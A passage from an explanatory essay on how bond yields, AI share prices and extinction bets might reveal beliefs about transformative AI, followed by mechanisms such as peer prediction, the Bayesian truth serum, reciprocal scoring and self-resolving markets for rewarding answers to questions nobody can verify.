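To quantify the change, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model in which markets are complete and one typical consumer stands in for everyone. They compared how the interest rates that bond prices imply for loans starting ten years ahead changed around AI releases and at other times. The average release lowered these rates by 0.098 percentage points.

By the interest-rate formula, with impatience unchanged and a risk aversion of 2, a fall of 0.098 points could mean that investors expected annual growth to be 0.049 points lower, that they lowered the annual probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 points, or a mixture of the two. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would have lowered rates more for distant years than for nearer ones, but the researchers found almost no sign of that.

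Each change is small, but over 30 releases they add up to 1.47 percentage points less expected growth a year, or a fall of 2.93 points in the annual probability of doom or bliss. A probability can't fall below zero, so if nothing between releases pushed it back up, investors must have started above 2.93 percent a year. That is about a one-in-four chance per decade, which few investors seem likely to have believed in 2022. The growth figure is also strange, because it would mean that three years of AI releases led investors to expect slower growth.

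### How yields could fall on good news

Other economists have suggested ways yields could fall even if investors expected AI to increase growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, from Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The people who determine the price of safe bonds are not those who gain most from AI.

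For example, suppose workers consume 60 units and the owners of AI companies consume 40. Everyone expects AI to raise the total to 120 next year, but workers will consume only 54 of it. If workers have logarithmic utility and no impatience, they will lend at an interest rate of −10 percent, because a dollar will be worth more to them next year. An observer who assumed that everyone shared the gains would conclude that investors expected the economy to shrink by 10 percent, although they expected it to grow by 20 percent. This example requires that something prevent the owners from borrowing heavily against their future wealth, since that would push the interest rate back up.

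Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, reaches a similar result through saving. AI shifts income toward owners of capital, who save more of it than workers do, and over time their savings push interest rates down. Workers do not have to lose for this to happen, and their wages are higher at the end of the boom than before it. But Caballero also finds that optimism raises interest rates during the boom. A long-term yield averages the rates investors expect over many years, so it could rise or fall.

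Government bonds may also become safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue that faster growth makes it easier for the United States to repay its debts, because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced it in.

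Around the 17 releases that Andrews and Farboodi first studied, the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days. Kung and Paron's figures would imply that investors had raised their forecasts of annual growth by about 0.01 percentage points. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, falling yields mean lower growth, so the two methods lead to opposite conclusions about whether the news was good or bad.

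If US debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should also have become cheaper around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern like this, which counts somewhat against this explanation. They say deciding among all the explanations is "beyond what our data can support".

None of these theories explains why yields fell after signs of faster progress but did not rise after signs of slower progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the Metaculus question was too narrow, because it covered only when an AI system would meet a particular set of criteria, and investors may have cared about other abilities. On a different question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the "slower" ones. The "slower" releases may therefore have been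 mild signs of faster progress. However, this evidence comes almost entirely from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast stayed above 95 percent from the fall of 2023.

### Why fear of AI could raise the price of AI shares

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields as a guide to beliefs about AI. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make AI shares worthless, that the company that develops transformative AI may not be listed on an exchange, and that a government might seize its profits. Faster growth can also lower share prices. If impatience is 1 percent and risk aversion is 2, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 5 percent. A share that will pay $1 next year, with payments that then grow with the economy, is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about $33, by the formula for perpetual claims in the discussion of Shiller's markets. If growth rises to 4 percent, the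 interest rate rises to 9 percent and the share's value falls to $20.

A high price for public AI shares may also reflect investors' fear of losing their income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a sudden leap in AI productivity that makes the economy richer but most households poorer. The greatest gains go to founders and early investors in private AI companies. Ordinary investors can't buy those stakes, so they buy public AI shares as partial insurance, which pushes up the price.

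In the main example, the leap raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less. With the risk aversion of 4 that Chen assumes, a dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by a fifth, so AI shares pay most when households most need the money. If the leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is about twice that of other shares. Most of this difference would disappear if households could buy stakes in the private companies.

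Extinction makes the difference smaller, because shares are no use as insurance against it. A 1 percent chance of a leap that everyone survives adds as much insurance value as a 2 percent chance of a leap that kills everyone half the time, so an observer could not tell from this part of the price which of the two investors expect. There is also little direct evidence that investors are buying shares as insurance against a leap. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved much differently around AI releases than at other times.

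AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity*, including its mathematics. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and a set of tests, wrote the preface and corrected a few errors by hand. In the preface, Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong unless the model leaves out extinction. Chen also says the agents should have treated consumption after extinction as undefined, not as zero. Under the model's utility function, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so setting consumption to zero would imply that money is most valuable after everyone has died.

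### Bets paid in advance

Two people can still bet on extinction if the pessimist receives the money first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

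Consider a simpler version in which a person takes $100 now and repays $200 in ten years if the world survives. If they discount future money at 3 percent a year, and x is the probability of extinction, they break even when

100 = (1 − x) × 200 / 1.03¹⁰.

This gives x = 1 − 1.344/2, or about 0.33. Someone who thinks extinction more likely than that expects to gain from the deal. The answer depends heavily on the interest rate:

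| Interest rate | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.19 |
| 7.2% | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the person has no cheaper way to get $100. But nobody repays an ordinary loan after extinction either, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a comment on the bet. A person who borrows $100 from a bank at 3 percent will owe $134 in ten years if the world survives, and nothing if it doesn't. However likely they think extinction is, that is better than owing $200. Spending $100 of their own savings would also cost them less. Whether a person accepts the bet may therefore depend on their access to credit rather than their beliefs about extinction. Caplan described the bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years.

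The bet also doesn't distinguish someone who fears extinction from someone who expects to become richer. Suppose the person has logarithmic utility and expects AI to make them twice as rich in ten years. Repaying $200 will hurt only as much as paying $100 would today, and discounting at 3 percent a year reduces this to about $74. They should accept the bet even if they are certain humanity will survive.

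The person who pays first has to consider whether they will get the money back. If Caplan thought there was a 20 percent chance that the other person would default even if the world survived, his break-even probability in the ten-year example would fall from 0.33 to 0.16. Death is another problem. Fox notes in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that a personal bet on extinction is really a bet that either humanity or the bettor will die. Caplan and Yudkowsky dealt with this by agreeing that their heirs would take over the bet.

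People may also bet for reasons unrelated to the odds. Yudkowsky wrote that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning record to save the world. With only $100 at stake, the joke or the publicity could have been worth more to him than the money.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet with more demanding terms. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until January 1, 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, a real interest rate of at least 19 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, Colbourn would need to put the chance of extinction by then at 44 percent or more to break even.

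Caplan argues that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would borrow as much as they could and spend it. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent also sees a 50 percent chance of having to repay the debt. A cautious person would not want to risk ruin if humanity survives, and banks lend little to people without collateral. A lack of heavy borrowing is therefore weak evidence that these people don't believe what they say.

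Saving decisions are no easier to interpret. Fox observes that a person who saves nothing for retirement may expect extinction or a utopia in which savings are useless, but most people who don't save just fail to plan ahead. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that deliberately combines the two extremes. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the economy but is unsure whether for better or worse, and he can win if the outcome is either dramatically good or dramatically bad.

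Robin Hanson, who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, suggested a different kind of security, a ticket to a shelter that could keep people alive through a disaster. Unlike money, a place in a shelter would be most valuable during the disaster, so ticket prices could rise with people's fears. Fox points out that the tickets would reveal beliefs only about disasters that a shelter could protect against. Ticket holders would also need time to reach the shelter, and the people at the door would have to let them in.

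## Questions nobody will ever settle: paying people on each other's answers

People in 2126 will probably be able to count the deaths from pandemics over the previous hundred years, but today's forecasters will not be alive to collect on a bet. No referee can ever settle other questions, such as how good a restaurant is or whether every post that a platform removed as misinformation was false. Researchers have designed several ways to pay people for answering both kinds of question, by comparing their answers with other people's instead of with the facts.

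Nobody can observe the effect of a policy either, because we see what happens with the policy or without it, but not both. Traders could bet on the number of deaths from an epidemic if the government requires masks, and get their money back if it doesn't. They could also bet on deaths without a requirement, and get their money back if the government imposes one. Each price would reveal a conditional belief, as Kalshi's contract on Khamenei did, but the difference between the prices need not be the effect of masks. Suppose a mild epidemic and a severe one are equally likely and would kill 100,000 and 400,000 people. Masks would prevent a tenth of the deaths in either case, and the government would require them in 10 percent of mild epidemics and 80 percent of severe ones. Traders should then expect 330,000 deaths if the government requires masks and about 155,000 if it doesn't, because a requirement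 is a sign of a severe epidemic. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by asking forecasters to suppose that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. That is the right question, but no event could settle a bet on it.

### Peer prediction

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a method called peer prediction for collecting honest reviews. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85 percent of the people who try it, and a bad one pleases 45 percent.

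Suppose Rita tries the product and dislikes it. She now thinks it is probably bad, but many people like even bad products, so she puts the chance that the next reviewer, Sam, will like it at 53.6 percent. If the organizer paid her for agreeing with Sam, she would expect to earn more by saying she liked it.

Miller and colleagues instead treat Rita's review as a forecast of Sam's. If she says she disliked the product, the organizer calculates a 53.6 percent chance that Sam will like it. If she says she liked it, the organizer calculates 71.2 percent. The organizer then pays her for the accuracy of that forecast under a proper scoring rule. For example, the payment could be $20 plus $10 times the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to Sam's actual review:

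| Rita's review | Payment if Sam says "liked" | Payment if Sam says "disliked" |
|---|---|---|
| "Liked" | $16.60 | $7.57 |
| "Disliked" | $13.76 | $12.33 |

Rita disliked the product, and she expects to earn $13.09 if she says so and $12.41 if she lies. If she had liked it, she would expect $13.99 for an honest review and $13.35 for a false one. She doesn't have to calculate any of this if she trusts the organizer to do it correctly and expects Sam to be honest.

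Miller and colleagues proved that such payments make honesty an equilibrium whenever reviewers who had different experiences also expect different things of the next reviewer. The payments can also encourage effort. An honest reviewer would earn $13.68 on average, 24 cents more than the $13.44 earned by someone who says "liked" without trying the product. If reviewers need an extra dollar to make trying the product worthwhile, the organizer has to make all the payments more than four times as large.

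The organizer also has to know how often good and bad products please people, and reviewers have to agree with those figures. A website with millions of past reviews might be able to estimate them, but for a new kind of question there may be no data to estimate them from.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require the organizer to know these figures. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer k receives the score

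ln(x_k / y_k) + x₁ ln(p₁ / x₁) + … + x_m ln(p_m / x_m),

where m is the number of possible answers, x₁ is the share of people who give answer 1, p₁ is this person's prediction of that share, and y₁ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of it. The other answers have the same three quantities. The first term rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The remaining terms add up to zero if the person's predictions are exactly right and to less than zero otherwise. Prelec also allows the organizer to give them a different weight.

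The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the product example, those who disliked the product expect 46 percent of the others to dislike it, while those who liked it expect 29 percent. Rita therefore has reason to think that the average prediction understates how many people share her dislike. The table shows the first term of the score when a large crowd answers honestly.

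| | Good product | Bad product |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "liked" | 85% | 45% |
| Average prediction of that share | 68% | 61% |
| Score for "liked" | +0.22 | −0.30 |
| Share who say "disliked" | 15% | 55% |
| Average prediction of that share | 31% | 37% |
| Score for "disliked" | −0.73 | +0.38 |

Rita thinks the product has a 79 percent chance of being bad. Her expected score is therefore +0.15 if she says she disliked it and −0.19 if she says she liked it. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in a large enough group whose members started with the same beliefs. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected value for the first term.

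Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognized brand names, scientific terms and similar items. A third of the items were invented, so the researchers knew that any claim to recognize those was false. People whose pay depended on the truth serum claimed to recognize fewer invented items than control groups did, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. This is good evidence that the payments can reduce bluffing, but weaker evidence about difficult forecasts, because people usually know whether they have heard of a brand.

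### When everyone gives the same answer

The main objection to these methods is that people, like the wedding guests Ada and Ben, can agree without being honest. If every reviewer in the peer-prediction example says "liked" regardless of their experience, each earns $16.60, compared with an average of $13.68 when everyone is honest. Nobody gains by answering differently, since a lone reviewer who says "disliked" earns $13.76. The reviewers also don't have to try the product.

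Miller and colleagues suggest making each reviewer fund somebody else's payment. If everyone says "liked", each reviewer then receives $16.60 and pays out $16.60, so the group gains nothing by colluding. Everyone saying "liked" is still an equilibrium, because a reviewer who answered differently would lose money. Miller and colleagues also suggest deciding who is compared with whom only after the reviews are in, and hiring an outside expert when the pattern of reviews looks suspicious. Under the truth serum, a unanimous answer that everyone predicted scores zero, which is less than people expect to earn on the first term by being honest.

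Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested a peer-prediction scheme in 2014 with an online game in which players repeatedly received private signals and reported them. The researchers generated the signals, so they could tell who was lying. Players often coordinated on reports that contained no information, even in versions of the game where some of these uninformative equilibria did not exist or paid badly. When their pay did not depend on each other's reports, most players consistently told the truth.

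The payments therefore made these players less honest. But telling the truth in the game took no effort, so rewards had little room to improve honesty. The result might be different when people have to do hours of research to form an opinion.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues try to solve the coordination problem by choosing who takes part. In reciprocal scoring, an organizer recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into separate groups and pays each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of another group.

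In one example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, say 100 million after a quick search, or say 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of the three numbers is an equilibrium if everyone expects it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and that they would reach the same number by doing it, their best choice is to do it too.

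The assumption that careful people will reach the same number is strong for a question about the next hundred years. If it is false, Bob could do the work and still lose because Anna chose a different model.

Forecasters may also ignore what they alone know. Suppose one reads an obscure article that raises her probability for an event from 20 to 60 percent. If she thinks the other group's median has a 25 percent chance of reflecting the article and will otherwise be 20 percent, she should report 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30 percent. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams that share information are unlikely to miss much. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that none does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Their reply is weaker for an expert's unpublished results, which the other team has no way to find.

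In June 2021 Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on ten questions that would soon have answers, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, the study had 1,284 people, recruited online and randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes. In another, they went to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. People in the third group, the control, knew that a lottery would decide their five winners.

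The table shows the median error in each group, calculated both for people's central estimates and for all five points they gave on their range of likely outcomes. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

| Group | Error of central estimate | Error of all five points | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Ordinary scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
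| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring clearly did better than the lottery. Its central estimates were about as accurate as those under ordinary scoring (p = 0.40), though the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It did slightly worse when all five points were taken together (p = 0.03). That measure may be misleading because it sums the squared distance of each point from the outcome, which favors people who give a narrow range whether or not they have reason to be confident.

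The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so people in the reciprocal group had good reason to expect honest forecasts from them. The panel would not have that incentive on a question that nobody will ever settle.

Karger and colleagues came closer to such a question in the summer of 2020, when they asked two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

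The similar rankings show that the forecasters could predict each other, which is what they were paid to do, but they are weaker evidence that the forecasters were accurate. Their median forecasts of total deaths without any new policy were 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for 2021 by late September. The ranking of the policies could still be right, and some later studies agreed with parts of it, although several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders. In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

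*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for very long-range questions. With this method, an organizer could ask forecasters about human extinction and pay them this year, while they can still use the money.

### A market that the last trader settles

Reciprocal scoring keeps the groups apart, so neither can learn from the other until the end. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) instead describes a market in which traders make forecasts in turn and see all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed probability of closing. When it closes, the last forecast determines what most of the earlier traders receive, and the final few traders receive a flat fee.

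If the previous forecast was q₀, a trader changes it to q, and the last forecast is r, the trader's payment is proportional to

r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

Suppose the organizer pays $100 times this amount. A trader who raises the forecast from 50 to 60 percent earns $6.07 if the market closes at 70 percent and loses $6.10 if it closes at 40 percent. A trader who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so traders earn less in the uninformative equilibrium where everyone does this than they would if everyone were honest. The organizer could create the same incentives with a security that pays the last forecast, for example 70 cents if the market closes at 70 percent.

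This arrangement could encourage traders to exaggerate. The payment is higher when a trader and the last trader agree on a confident forecast than when they agree on an uncertain one, so a trader might overstate the evidence to make the last trader more confident. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this incentive shrinks as more people with independent information trade in between. With enough of them, a trader has so little influence on the last forecast that reporting honestly earns the most.

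Their main theorem is that honest reporting is an equilibrium if enough traders come between each scored trader and the last one. The theorem's formula implies that the last trader need only come at least 31 places after each scored trader if people have the same kind of information as the reviewers of Miller and colleagues' product. The organizer would then pay the final 31 traders a flat fee. To score about 100 others on average, the organizer would close the market with probability 1/131 after each forecast.

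The theorem assumes that traders are risk neutral, start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and know all this about each other. Each trader's information must also be independent of the others' given the true answer, and it can't be too weak or too strong. Independence is easy to violate. If a hundred traders have read the same flawed study, the last one may repeat its error, and the market will then reward everyone else who did.

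*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design promising but questions several of these assumptions and the power of the last trader. It also points out that traders must not care what the answer is. A company that sells a drug might willingly lose a few thousand dollars to make the market indicate that the drug works. Closing the market at random makes it hard to trade last on purpose, but the company could improve its chances by trading from many accounts. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts or putting trusted people at the end. They report that methods like theirs have been tested only a few times, with mixed results, and leave tests of their own market to future work.

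### Sharing reasons as well as probabilities

As in the Iowa caucus example, people can report honestly without revealing what they know together. *Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely possibilities: a hypothesis H, which is true, and two alternatives, A and B. One expert knows that A is false and another knows that B is false. Each honestly reports a 50 percent chance of H, although together they could prove H.

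An organizer could publish the answers and ask again. If the experts assume they have ruled out different alternatives, both will say 100 percent. If they assume they have the same information, both will still say 50 percent. If they know how much probability each has ruled out but consider every amount of overlap equally likely, they will say about 69 percent. An outsider who sees only the final number can't tell how much of the evidence it reflects.

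Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money market on whether a hypothesis is true, with a chat room where experts can share their reasons. When the market closes, a random draw decides the outcome, and the chance of "true" equals the final price. If the price is 50 cents and an expert can prove the hypothesis, the expert can buy "true", post the proof and expect a profit when the other traders read it and the price rises. The organizer can then convert the play money into real rewards.

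In a laboratory experiment that Osipov and Osipov cite, traders tried to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. The researchers already knew the order. The market failed to combine traders' private information in half the cases when they had to infer it from prices, but the final price matched the correct probability every time when all the information was public. This supports sharing reasons openly, but the researchers had supplied the evidence, so traders couldn't make it up.

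In the proposed market, a convincing fake experiment could raise the price just as a real one could. Any price can also be self-fulfilling, as with Kalshi's contract after everyone had heard that Khamenei was dead. *Evidence Markets* (2026) considers using peer prediction to check evidence when nobody knows the truth, but the checkers could coordinate on a false answer.

### The assumption that replaces verification

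Under an ordinary contract, someone who bets on a false answer loses even if everyone else gives the same answer, because the referee checks the facts. Methods that compare answers, like Polymarket's penalty for losing voters, depend on each person expecting somebody else to be honest, and on a shared understanding of how honest answers vary with the truth. In peer prediction, that understanding is a set of numbers, such as the 85 and 45 percent in the product example. Without it, the organizer couldn't use Sam's review to judge whether Rita's was honest.

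No scoring formula can fully replace that expectation. Suppose everyone who answers a truth-serum survey swaps "liked" and "disliked" in both their answers and their predictions. Each person's score will be the same as if everyone had been honest, and nobody will gain by switching back alone. An observer who takes the answers at face value will conclude that people disliked a product they actually liked.

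The more convincing replies to the coordination problem therefore rely on people who have another reason to be honest, such as Anna, the trusted traders at the end of the market, or the outside expert who checks suspicious reviews. The organizer still needs a reason to trust them. Karger and colleagues chose the forecasters for their COVID-19 tournament based on their records on earlier questions, most of which had checkable answers.
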